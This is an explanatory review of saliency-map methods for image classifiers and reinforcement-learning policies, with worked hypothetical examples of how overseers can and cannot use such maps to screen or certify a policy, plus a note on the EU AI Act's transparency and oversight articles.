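For *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025), Faruqui, McIntire and colleagues recorded Bewick's wrens, small songbirds, in Arizona and New Mexico. They turned 2,660 four-second clips into spectrograms, which are images of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Their network told two regional variants of the song apart with 94.8% accuracy. They then combined the network's Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT maps, trying both the average and the maximum.

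Both methods work backward through the network, so the study doesn't test a combination of the two families. The researchers also ran LIME and SHAP but left them out of the combination. LIME marked different parts of the same image on repeated runs, and sometimes marked empty areas.

Their numerical evidence is the share of each map that scores above a threshold, for thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9. The maximum had the largest share, and they take this as a sign that it captures more of the relevant features. But its share can never be smaller than either map's, because any pixel above the threshold in one map is also above it in the maximum. Taking the maximum of a good map and random noise would raise the share too.

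Combining the maps can hide a difference between them. For one of the two song variants, Grad-CAM often marked the reverberation after the song, while DeepLIFT marked only the song. Taking the maximum of the two maps keeps the mark on the reverberation, and averaging them halves it. Faruqui and colleagues treat the mark as a flaw in Grad-CAM, and it may well be one, since Grad-CAM's coarse grid can spread saliency past the end of the song. But if the birds of one variant happened to sing in places with more echo, the network could have learned to use the echo as a shortcut. Removing the reverberation from the clips and running the network again would test this.

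### Fusion-CAM

*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate method, which combines gradient-based Grad-CAM with perturbation-based Score-CAM and treats pixels differently depending on whether the two maps agree. Score-CAM uses the network's feature maps as masks. It enlarges each mask to the size of the image, hides what the mask doesn't cover, and weights the mask by the network's score for the masked image.

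Fusion-CAM has three steps:

1. It sets the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM map to zero.
2. It gives each map a weight equal to the class score for the image seen through that map, minus the score for a black image. It then adds the two weighted maps.
3. It weights this sum in the same way, which gives a map L₁, and compares it pixel by pixel with the weighted Score-CAM map L₂.

The final score depends on the similarity S = 1 − |L₁ − L₂|:

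$$L = S \cdot \max(L_1, L_2) + (1 - S)\cdot\frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}$$

If d is the difference between the two scores, this simplifies to the larger score minus d²/2. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.88, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.58. The result is close to a union unless the maps disagree strongly. Dekdegue and colleagues object to an earlier method that multiplies two maps, because a relevant region disappears if either map is near zero there.

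The comparison favors Score-CAM, because L₁ already contains the Score-CAM map. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for each map and 1 for their sum. A pixel that only Score-CAM marks, with a score of 1, has 0.5 in both L₁ and L₂, so it counts as perfect agreement and ends up with 0.5. A pixel that only Grad-CAM marks, with the same score, has 0.5 in L₁ and 0 in L₂, and ends up with 0.375.

Dekdegue and colleagues tested the method on photographs and on images of diseased plants. The table shows their results for the ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet photographs. "Average drop" is the average percentage by which the class score falls when the network receives only the parts of the image that the map highlights. "Average increase" is the share of images for which the score rises instead. The deletion score is the area under the deletion curve, as a percentage.

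| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.3 | 30.2 | 18.2 | 0.03 |
| Score-CAM | 20.1 | 32.9 | 21.1 | 4.04 |
| Plain sum of the two | 18.0 | 36.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.3 | 42.3 | 19.3 | 4.22 |

Even the plain sum did better than either map alone on average drop and average increase. However, maps that cover more of the image tend to get better scores on average drop. A map with a score of 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so its drop is zero. Such a map gains nothing on average increase, but Fusion-CAM sets its weights using the same kind of masked image that both measures use, which may give it an advantage.

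The deletion test uses only the order of the pixels, so a map doesn't score better by highlighting more of the image. On that test, Fusion-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM alone. In the reverse test, which adds pixels to an empty image in order of saliency, it did better than both of its components. When Dekdegue and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from this insertion score, Fusion-CAM reached 47.9, compared with 43.0 for Grad-CAM and 43.8 for Score-CAM. But Group-CAM, which uses gradients to build a small number of masks and scores them much as Score-CAM does, reached 47.6 in about an eighth of the time. So on ImageNet, most of the gain on this measure didn't require merging two separate maps.

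### Estimating perturbations from one gradient

A hybrid can use gradients to estimate the effect of a perturbation, instead of merging two finished maps. *One-Step Pixel-Level Perturbation-Based Saliency Detector* (Kim, Cho and Chung, 2021) starts from the problem that changing a pixel in only one way can understate its importance. For example, darkening an already dark pixel changes little.

They consider every possible change Δ to a pixel's red, green and blue values. If g is the gradient for those three values, the output changes by about Δ·g. Squaring this and adding it up over a 7 by 7 window around the pixel gives, apart from a constant factor,

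$$\Delta^\top J\, \Delta, \qquad J = \sum_{\text{window}} g\,g^\top$$

The eigenvalues of J show how strongly the output responds to colour changes in different directions, and Kim and colleagues combine them into one score per pixel. Suppose a single pixel has the gradient (1, −1, 0). Darkening all three colours equally has no effect, because the red and green contributions cancel. Raising red by 0.1 and lowering green by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. The largest eigenvalue of J is 2, so a score that uses it can detect the sensitivity that uniform darkening misses.

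The method needs only one backward pass and processed about 190 to 210 images a second on ResNet-50, compared with 228 for the plain gradient and 9 for integrated gradients. Kim and colleagues also ran the remove-and-retrain test on two networks and three datasets, and accuracy fell fastest with their method in four of the six combinations. Averaging plain gradients over the same window did worse, so the method's advantage doesn't come from smoothing alone.

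The hybrid was compared only with gradient-based methods, so these results don't show that it matches real perturbations. In the saturation case, where the gradient is zero, the estimated effect of any change is also zero. The hybrid can reveal colour directions that a fixed perturbation misses, but it can't detect effects that the gradient doesn't capture. It is a gradient-based map interpreted in terms of perturbations, so it doesn't combine evidence from both families.

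### Finding the situations where explanations agree

Herbinger and colleagues use GRANITE to divide data into regions where explanations agree, but the method does not combine the scores. Each region is a group of inputs, such as "working days", rather than a part of an image.

The method builds a decision tree. At each step, it tries splitting the data on each feature, at up to 40 points per feature in the main experiments, and recomputes both explanations within the two resulting groups. It keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement between the two explanations. Afterwards, it undoes splits that reduced the disagreement too little to justify an extra group.

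Herbinger and colleagues split data into groups to reduce the disagreement between two explanations of models that predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features, such as the time, temperature and humidity. One explanation measured each feature's effect with all other features present, and the other with all of them absent. The two disagreed about the effect of the hour because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. For a neural network, one level of splits reduced the disagreement to 26% of its original size, two levels to 10%, and three levels, which allow up to eight groups, to 3%.

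The two methods can agree within a group and still give incomplete scores. In the earlier example with the term 3x₁x₂, splitting the data by x₂ makes the explanations of x₁ agree. But x₂ no longer varies within either group, so both methods give it a score of zero, although the model depends on it. A reader needs the tree as well as the scores to see that dependence.

GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly. If they change gradually, it may need so many groups that the result is hard to interpret. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on tabular data and with methods that remove features, not with gradient maps. A reviewer of a Pong policy could still apply the idea by computing the overlap between gradient and blur maps on many frames, then using a decision tree to find situations where the overlap is low, such as when the ball is near the paddle.

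### Retraining a policy so that its maps agree

*Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2022) takes another approach, called DIGR. It trains a new policy whose gradient maps resemble the old policy's blur maps, instead of combining the maps of an existing policy. DIGR aims to produce maps that are as readable as blur maps and as fast to compute as gradient maps.

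They first train an ordinary policy, the teacher, and compute its blur maps for a set of stored frames. They then train a second network, the student, from random weights. The training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,P_i \le \lambda} G_i \;+\; \alpha\, D\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{student}}\big)$$

averaged over frames. P_i is the teacher's blur saliency at pixel i, G_i is the student's gradient saliency there, and both run from 0 to 1. The first term penalises the student's gradient wherever the teacher's blur map is below a threshold λ, which they set to 0.1. The second penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities, and α sets its weight.

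One of their tasks is set in a small grid room where a red agent has to pick up a green object and ignore a blue and a yellow one. They assumed that the agent and the green object are important and that empty tiles are not. For each map, the table shows the total saliency on each of these. The AUC is the chance that a random important pixel scores higher than a random unimportant one.

| Policy and map | Saliency on agent and target | Saliency on empty tiles | AUC |
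|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, plain gradient | 56.0 | 278.1 | 0.840 |
| Teacher, guided backpropagation | 82.8 | 35.7 | 0.993 |
| Teacher, blur | 86.1 | 77.8 | 0.989 |
| Student, plain gradient | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.997 |

The student performed about as well as the teacher in this task, in Breakout and in a driving simulator. In the simulator, a blur map took 0.97 seconds to compute, and about 19 new camera images arrived in that time. A gradient map took 0.002 seconds. The student was also much more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input designed to make a policy act badly.

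But the student's gradient map describes only the student. The two networks have different weights, and in one Breakout test in the journal version, *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation* (2023), the student had five convolutional layers while the teacher had three. Distillation makes the two networks act similarly on the training frames, but the same actions can have different causes. Suppose the opponent's paddle in Pong is always level with the ball. A teacher that follows the paddle and a student that follows the ball would act identically on every normal frame. The student's gradient map would correctly mark the ball, but a reviewer who used it to explain the teacher would miss the teacher's dependence on the paddle.

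DIGR discourages this particular switch, because the teacher's blur map would mark the paddle but not the ball. But it penalises gradients only where the teacher's saliency is low, and doesn't require the student to use everything the teacher's map marks. The attack results also show that the two networks respond differently to some inputs.

A developer can avoid the problem by deploying the student instead of the teacher. The gradient map then describes the policy in use, but its agreement with the teacher's blur map results from training, so it is not independent confirmation. The zero saliency on empty tiles also does not prove that the student ignores them, because training can make the gradient at a pixel zero while the network still reacts to a larger change there, as in the saturation case. Comparing the student's gradient maps with its own blur maps would test for this, but Xing and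 colleagues compare the gradient maps with the teacher's blur maps.

### Keeping the maps apart

A merged map hides which method marked a region, and that information can help explain why the methods disagree. When Beylier and colleagues ran four methods on Breakout agents, they could see that SmoothGrad gave the bricks an unusually large share only because they hadn't averaged the maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise recommends reporting several methods in parallel for medical and other high-stakes uses. It proposes four steps for investigating a disagreement:

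1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts.
2. Compare their baselines and how they fill in absent parts.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more computation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps don't account for the difference.

The formulas in DIGR make a good example. The blur score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities before and after the blur. The gradient score for pixel i is

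$$\Big|\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial s_i}\Big|$$

where π(a) is the probability of action a and s_i is the pixel's value. This is the derivative of half the sum of the squared probabilities, which is larger when the policy is more certain. It therefore measures what would make the policy more or less certain, not what would change its choice.

In an invented frame, the green object is directly behind the agent, and the policy gives "turn left" and "turn right" a probability of 0.5 each. The gradient score is then zero for every pixel, because any increase in one probability cancels the decrease in the other. Blurring the green object changes the probabilities to 0.18 and 0.82, which gives a blur score of 0.26, so only the blur map marks the object.

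In the first step, the reviewer finds that the two scores measure different outputs, and switches both methods to the logit for "left" minus the logit for "right". Blurring the green object lowers this difference from 0 to −1.5. Since the blur covers a whole patch, the reviewer also has to add up the gradient's contributions over that patch.

In the second step, the reviewer gives the gradient the same baseline by multiplying each pixel's derivative by the amount the blur changes that pixel. Suppose the products add up to −0.2. The gradient now marks the green object too, but it predicts a much smaller effect than the blur has. The third step, repeating the calculation with more random samples, changes nothing here because neither number depends on them. The reviewer would use several times as many masks for RISE, or noisy copies for SmoothGrad.

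The remaining gap between −0.2 and −1.5 is a substantive disagreement caused by the network's nonlinear response to the blur. To locate the nonlinearity, the reviewer can apply the blur at partial strength. Suppose the difference between the logits falls by 0.05 at a quarter of full strength, 0.1 at half and 0.9 at three quarters. The gradient is then accurate up to half strength, and the policy's response changes sharply beyond that.

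An average of the original maps would have shown only a fainter mark on the green object. Keeping the maps separate lets the reviewer ask more specifically whether the policy stops recognising the object or reacts to an unfamiliar smear. The reviewer can test this by moving the green object to another tile, which produces a normal frame, and checking whether the agent turns towards it.

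## What can an overseer conclude from saliency maps of a policy?

An overseer may want a saliency map to show that a policy relies on a particular object, or that it relies on nothing else. Maps help much more with the first conclusion than with the second. Moving the object and watching how the agent responds can confirm that the policy relies on it, but can't rule out that the policy also relies on other things.

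In screening, an overseer uses a saliency map to choose which input regions to test. If a driving policy's map highlights a billboard, the overseer removes the billboard in a simulator and checks whether the car drives differently. One clear change in behaviour is enough to show that the policy relies on the billboard, regardless of how good the map was.

In certification, an overseer sees that the map marks only sensible objects and concludes that the policy uses nothing else. That conclusion covers every other part of the frame, alone and in combination, on every frame the policy will receive. A map of one frame can't support it, and even a thousand maps can't if the method misses some kinds of input that the policy uses. A developer could also train a network so that its maps look harmless.

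### How much is a clean map worth?

A clean map is still some evidence that a policy doesn't rely on a shortcut. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 policies rely on one, and that maps reveal it in 70 of them but also mark something suspicious in 90 of the 900 sound policies. A suspicious map raises the chance of a shortcut from 10% to 44% (70 of 160), which easily justifies a test. A clean map lowers it to 3.6% (30 of 840), which might be an acceptable risk for a policy that plays a game, but probably not for one that drives a car.

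A second clean map, from a method with the same error rates, lowers the chance to 1.2% if the two methods' errors are independent, but leaves it at 3.6% if both methods are wrong about exactly the same policies.

Nobody knows what share of natural shortcuts a method reveals. An overseer can estimate this by planting shortcuts, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels. But even if the maps reveal all of 20 planted shortcuts, the method could miss up to about 14% of such shortcuts, because a method with that miss rate would reveal all 20 about 5% of the time. Natural shortcuts are also probably harder to spot than planted ones.

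A map can also mark the right object when the policy uses it in the wrong way, as with the Pong agents that used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar problem in brain imaging, called reverse inference, in which researchers inferred a particular mental process from activity in a brain region that takes part in many. In the same way, a saliency map might highlight a pedestrian because the policy gives way to people or because it uses upright shapes to find the edge of the road. The paper recommends testing a finding against explicit alternatives, so an overseer should write down the rival explanations before running the test.

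### Why disagreement hurts certification more than screening

When gradient-based and perturbation-based maps mark different regions, an overseer who is screening for shortcuts has more regions to test. Some will be false alarms, which take time to test but do no other harm. The same disagreement is a problem for certification, because each confirmed shortcut that only one method marked is one that the other missed.

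Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and a similar calculation works here. Suppose that tests confirm n_G shortcuts that the gradient maps marked and n_P that the perturbation maps marked, and that m shortcuts are on both lists. If the two methods find shortcuts independently, the total number is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_G\, n_P}{m}$$

The overseer found six shortcuts from the gradient maps and five from the perturbation maps, with three on both lists, and so has confirmed eight. The estimated total is 10, which leaves about two that neither method marked. If all five shortcuts from the perturbation maps had also been on the gradient list, the overseer would have confirmed only six, but the estimated total would also be six, leaving none to find.

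Less overlap therefore means more confirmed problems and more problems still hidden. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It is also probably too low, because perturbation-based and gradient-based methods both tend to miss the same redundant inputs, and the calculation doesn't account for these shared misses.

### A worked case: braking for a pedestrian

A hypothetical driving policy chooses between braking and keeping its speed. In one frame, it brakes at a crossing where there is a pedestrian and a sign. The gradient map is brightest on the pedestrian, while the blur map is brightest on the sign. An overseer who saw only the gradient map would probably be satisfied that the policy was braking for the pedestrian.

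The overseer first makes the maps comparable, using the steps described earlier for investigating a disagreement. Both maps now explain the logit for "brake" minus the logit for "keep speed". This difference is 3.0 on the original frame, and the policy brakes whenever it is above zero. The overseer then compares the effect of blurring each object with the effect the gradient predicts.

| Blurred object | Fall predicted from the gradient | Measured fall |
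|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Crossing sign | 0.1 | 2.4 |

The maps still disagree about the sign, because its effect has saturated. Yet even with the sign blurred, the difference is 0.6 and the policy still brakes. The maps therefore leave three explanations open:

- The policy brakes for pedestrians, and the blurred sign merely confuses it. Removing the sign cleanly should then change nothing.
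- The policy brakes for signs. It should then brake at empty crossings and drive on when a pedestrian steps out elsewhere.
- Either one is enough. The policy should then brake whenever it sees a pedestrian or a sign.

A simulator can render all four combinations as normal scenes, without blur or holes. The overseer runs 200 drives of each on varied streets and counts how often the policy brakes.

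| | Sign | No sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 200 of 200 | 124 of 200 |
| No pedestrian | 188 of 200 | 2 of 200 |

The policy depends mostly on the sign. It brakes at 94% of empty crossings that have one. The gradient map correctly marked pedestrians as an influence on the policy, since they raise the braking rate from 1% to 62% when there is no sign. But the policy still fails to brake for the other 38% of pedestrians at those crossings, so an overseer who took the map as proof of safety would have approved a dangerous car.

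The overseer refuses approval, and the developers retrain the policy on scenes where pedestrians are away from crossings and scenes where crossings are empty. The old maps don't describe the new policy, so the overseer makes new ones to look for other possible problems, such as reliance on the painted stripes. The overseer also repeats the drives on new streets.

Suppose the new policy brakes in all of 300 drives with a pedestrian and no sign. The overseer can then be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such scenes. Showing with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 drives without a failure. Both figures apply only to scenes like those the simulator generates. Behavioural tests can miss failures too, but they give the overseer an upper bound on the failure rate for a stated set of situations, which a clean saliency map does not.

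If removing the sign had changed nothing, the overseer would have treated the blur map's mark as a false alarm. The overseer would still have had to base approval on the drives.

### Screening a network that reads X-ray data

Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes a recent case in which maps and tests together exposed a shortcut, though in a network that was not a policy. In a study published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University compared two networks that estimate how much of each of two crystal forms a titanium alloy contains. The networks work from X-ray diffraction images, which record how the material scatters X-rays.

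The researchers first trained both networks on everyday photographs, and one of them also on simulated diffraction images. They then fine-tuned both on 250 real diffraction images. Both were highly accurate in conventional tests, but robustness tests and attention maps showed that the network that had not been trained on simulated images relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other concentrated on the Bragg reflections, the parts of the pattern that reflect the crystal structure.

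Accuracy alone would not have separated the two networks, just as game scores did not separate the agents with and without hint pixels. The robustness tests also matter, because a map that is bright on the background could be a false alarm, like the halos that blur produces around small objects. The tests provide separate evidence that the reliance on the background was real. The second network could still use some of the background, even though its map looks reassuring.

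### Masking and gradients on a robot policy

Researchers now apply both families to much larger policies than the Atari agents. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies π0.5, a robot policy that takes camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of movements. The paper's method changes how the late layers update the policy's internal state, without retraining. The researchers used saliency to check whether this makes the policy depend more on the object it has to handle.

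For the perturbation test, they replaced the object's pixels with the average colour of the image and measured the relative change in the internal state h at a late layer:

$$\frac{\lVert h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{masked}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{original}} \rVert}$$

STAR raised this score from 0.056 to 0.087. Any masking might disturb the network, so the researchers also masked the same number of scattered pixels and, separately, a background rectangle of similar size, and used the larger response as a control. Masking the object had 1.81 times the control's effect without STAR and 1.98 times with it.

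These ratios show that the object matters more than the background, but they also imply that the control response rose by 42%, from about 0.031 to 0.044, compared with 55% for the object. Most of the change is therefore a greater sensitivity to masking in general, although Zhao and colleagues take the ratios as a sign that the increase is specific to the object. A reviewer who saw only the object's score would have overestimated the object-specific effect.

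For the gradient test, they measured how strongly each pixel influences the chosen movement and what share of this influence comes from pixels on the object. The share rose on all five versions of a simulated benchmark, which vary the wording of the instruction, the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the task and the surroundings. The two families therefore agreed on the direction of the change. However, the masking test concerned an internal state and the gradient test the final movement, and both added up scores over the whole object, so the results don't measure how much the two families overlap.

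Maps of the policy's attention, by contrast, hardly changed. An overseer who monitored only those maps would have missed a change that the other two methods detected.

The results also show that a better-looking map may be weak evidence of better performance. With STAR, the policy's average success rate rose from 48.2% to 50.1%, but only because success rose from 6.8% to 18.8% on the version with altered tasks and slightly on the version with altered objects. On the other three versions, success fell by 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points, although the share of the gradient on the object rose there too. These falls may be due to chance. Still, sensitivity to the right object is not enough for competent handling of it, since the policy failed more than 90% of the time when objects started in unfamiliar positions, with or without STAR.

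A real robot running the policy put a pear in a bowl in 19 of 40 attempts with STAR and 17 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What maps do for the people who read them

Even an accurate map helps oversight only if people draw correct conclusions from it. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that saliency maps of image classifiers did little to help real users understand the models in complex scenarios, though they were sufficient for finding biases in simpler settings. This fits the hint-pixel experiment, where the shortcut was simple and easy to see, and suggests that saliency maps are better suited to screening a policy for conspicuous faults than to understanding it in general.

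Fel considers two explanations. The networks may reason too differently from people, or the maps may reveal too little, since they show which part of the input a network relies on but not which feature of that part it uses. A bright patch on a pedestrian's legs, for example, could mean that the network is responding to their shape, their movement or the colour of the trousers.

Zuo, Khan and colleagues report a more positive result in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. They trained a separate network, VisionMask, to produce a saliency map for each action an agent could take. During training, the agent stays fixed and receives altered frames. VisionMask scores better if the marked region is small, if that region alone leads the agent to its original action, and if the rest of the frame leads the agent to favor no particular action.

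Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine game situations with the agent's action and VisionMask's map, and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. Over 89% said they did. The researchers conclude that the maps help users "calibrate appropriate trust", but their question doesn't test this. Calibrated trust means trusting an agent less when it is about to make a mistake, and people can find a map helpful without being able to predict the agent's mistakes.

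Maps can also make people perform worse. In the chess study by Puri and colleagues, players solved fewer puzzles with maps that used Greydanus-style scoring than with no map, apparently because they followed the maps to irrelevant pieces. This is indirect evidence of over-reliance, which means depending on an aid even when it is misleading.

Researchers could measure over-reliance on a policy's maps directly by showing people good and bad decisions, with and without maps, and counting how often they accept the bad ones. If maps raise acceptance of good and bad decisions equally, they increase trust without improving oversight. Practitioners surveyed by Krishna and colleagues often chose between conflicting maps by intuition, so this result seems possible.

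#### Does a sufficient region rule out other cues?

VisionMask also seems to offer more assurance than an ordinary saliency map. In a driving simulator, the agent chose its original action from the marked region alone in 98.1% of test frames. But the marked region can be enough to reproduce the action even if the policy also uses other parts of the frame.

The braking case shows that a map can pass the test without marking every region the policy uses. The invented policy brakes 94% of the time when there is a sign but no pedestrian, so a map that marks only the sign would usually pass. A map that marks only the pedestrian would pass 62% of the time. Each region can be sufficient on the same frame, and neither map would show that the policy also uses the region it leaves out.

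For a car that makes ten decisions a second, the remaining 1.9% amounts to a different action about every five seconds. VisionMask is also trained directly to produce maps that preserve the action, which partly explains why it scores higher than other methods. Zuo and colleagues compared it with perturbation methods and another trained explainer, but not with gradient maps.

The researchers also used the maps to choose which objects to test by removing them, which is easier to defend. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a map marked a dangerous plant when the agent moved left. After the researchers removed the plant, the agent jumped right instead. In *Enduro*, removing the car ahead made the agent accelerate. These changes in behavior show that the marked objects affected the agent's choices, even if the maps are wrong elsewhere.

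### Are saliency maps inadequate for safety-critical policies?

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, in *xSRL*, take the strongest position against saliency maps, which they consider inadequate for safety-critical reinforcement learning. The maps explain individual decisions, whereas a policy's safety depends on sequences of decisions and their later consequences. They also don't show whether an agent is violating a safety constraint.

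This is a fair objection to using maps as the main evidence of safety. A map can correctly mark a pedestrian while the policy brakes one second too late, and at 50 kilometres an hour the car covers 14 metres in that second. The objection is weaker when maps are used for screening, where they only have to suggest what to test.

Their alternative, xSRL, summarises an agent's behaviour as a graph. Each node is a group of similar situations, and each arrow is an action that leads from one group to another. Two additional networks estimate the future reward and the risk of a safety violation for each node.

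In one study, 270 participants watched agents in a simulated navigation task and answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. One group saw only the reward and risk estimates for single situations, another saw only the graph, and a third saw both.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents under attack | Correct answers, agents with a safety mechanism |
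|---|---|---|
| Estimates for single situations | 48% | 69% |
| Graph | 60% | 74% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60% | 77% |

The overview of the whole strategy clearly helped. But none of the groups saw saliency maps, so the study doesn't compare xSRL with them. Shefin and colleagues support their conclusion about saliency maps with arguments rather than with this experiment.

People can also feel sure of an explanation that has not helped them, whether it is a heat map or a numerical estimate. For one protected agent in the study, only 40% of participants who saw the estimates for single situations picked it as the safer of two agents, which is no better than guessing. Yet 52.6% of the responses in that condition were given with high confidence.

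The graphs are not reliable enough for certification either. They correctly predicted 63% of the actions of an agent that was not under attack, but only 32 to 34% for agents with a safety mechanism. The error in the risk estimates ranged from 33 to 63% across agents.

xSRL also lets an overseer act on the risk estimates. The researchers forced the agent to take harmful actions in the situations the graph marked as risky, and doing this half of the time reduced its safety by about 72%. They then added a shield, which substitutes an action from a separate safety policy whenever the estimated risk of the agent's action exceeds a threshold. A shield can prevent harm even if nobody knows which input misled the agent, but only where the risk estimate is accurate. Forcing bad actions also doesn't test whether the agent misreads its surroundings.

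#### Concepts and mathematical guarantees

Fel prefers to supplement maps with concepts, which are recurring visual patterns that a network has learned, such as wheels or fur. The CRAFT method extracts these concepts from the network automatically and scores how much each contributes to an output. This could tell the overseer of the braking policy that a bright region reflects the sign's red border and not its shape. But Fel shows that the scoring step implicitly uses saliency methods, applied to concepts instead of pixels. The overseer therefore still has to choose between gradients and removal, and still faces problems such as saturation and redundancy.

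Mathematical guarantees are more relevant for certification. Fel's thesis includes EVA, a saliency method that uses verified perturbation analysis. This analysis calculates limits on the output for every allowed change to the input, while ordinary perturbation methods test only some of them.

Another approach restricts the network itself. Fel studies 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does:

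$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Suppose such a policy's logit for "brake" exceeds its logit for "keep speed" by 0.5, and that 100 background pixels may each change by up to 0.03. The input then changes by at most √100 × 0.03 = 0.3. The difference between the two logits can change by at most √2 times as much, or 0.42, so the policy still brakes. This bound holds for every pattern of such changes, including combinations that no saliency map would reveal.

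With this guarantee, the overseer can rule out a dependence on faint patterns in that part of this frame, but not on the objects there. If an object disappears, each of the 100 pixels may change by 0.5, and the limit on the change in the logit difference is then 7.1, which is too large to rule anything out.

### What the EU AI Act asks of an overseer

European law also distinguishes between having an explanation and being able to use it. Article 13 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system can understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's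 output.

Neither article requires saliency maps. Article 14 mentions available interpretation tools only as an example of what can help people interpret an output. A developer who supplies maps would better serve the purpose of both articles by also stating which output the maps explain, which baseline they use, and which kinds of reliance the maps have missed in tests. Without that information, a reassuring heat map beside every decision could increase the bias that Article 14 warns about.

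The 2024 text set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check the current timetable. The two articles don't apply directly to cars, but the Commission must take the same requirements into account when it writes future rules for approving vehicles.
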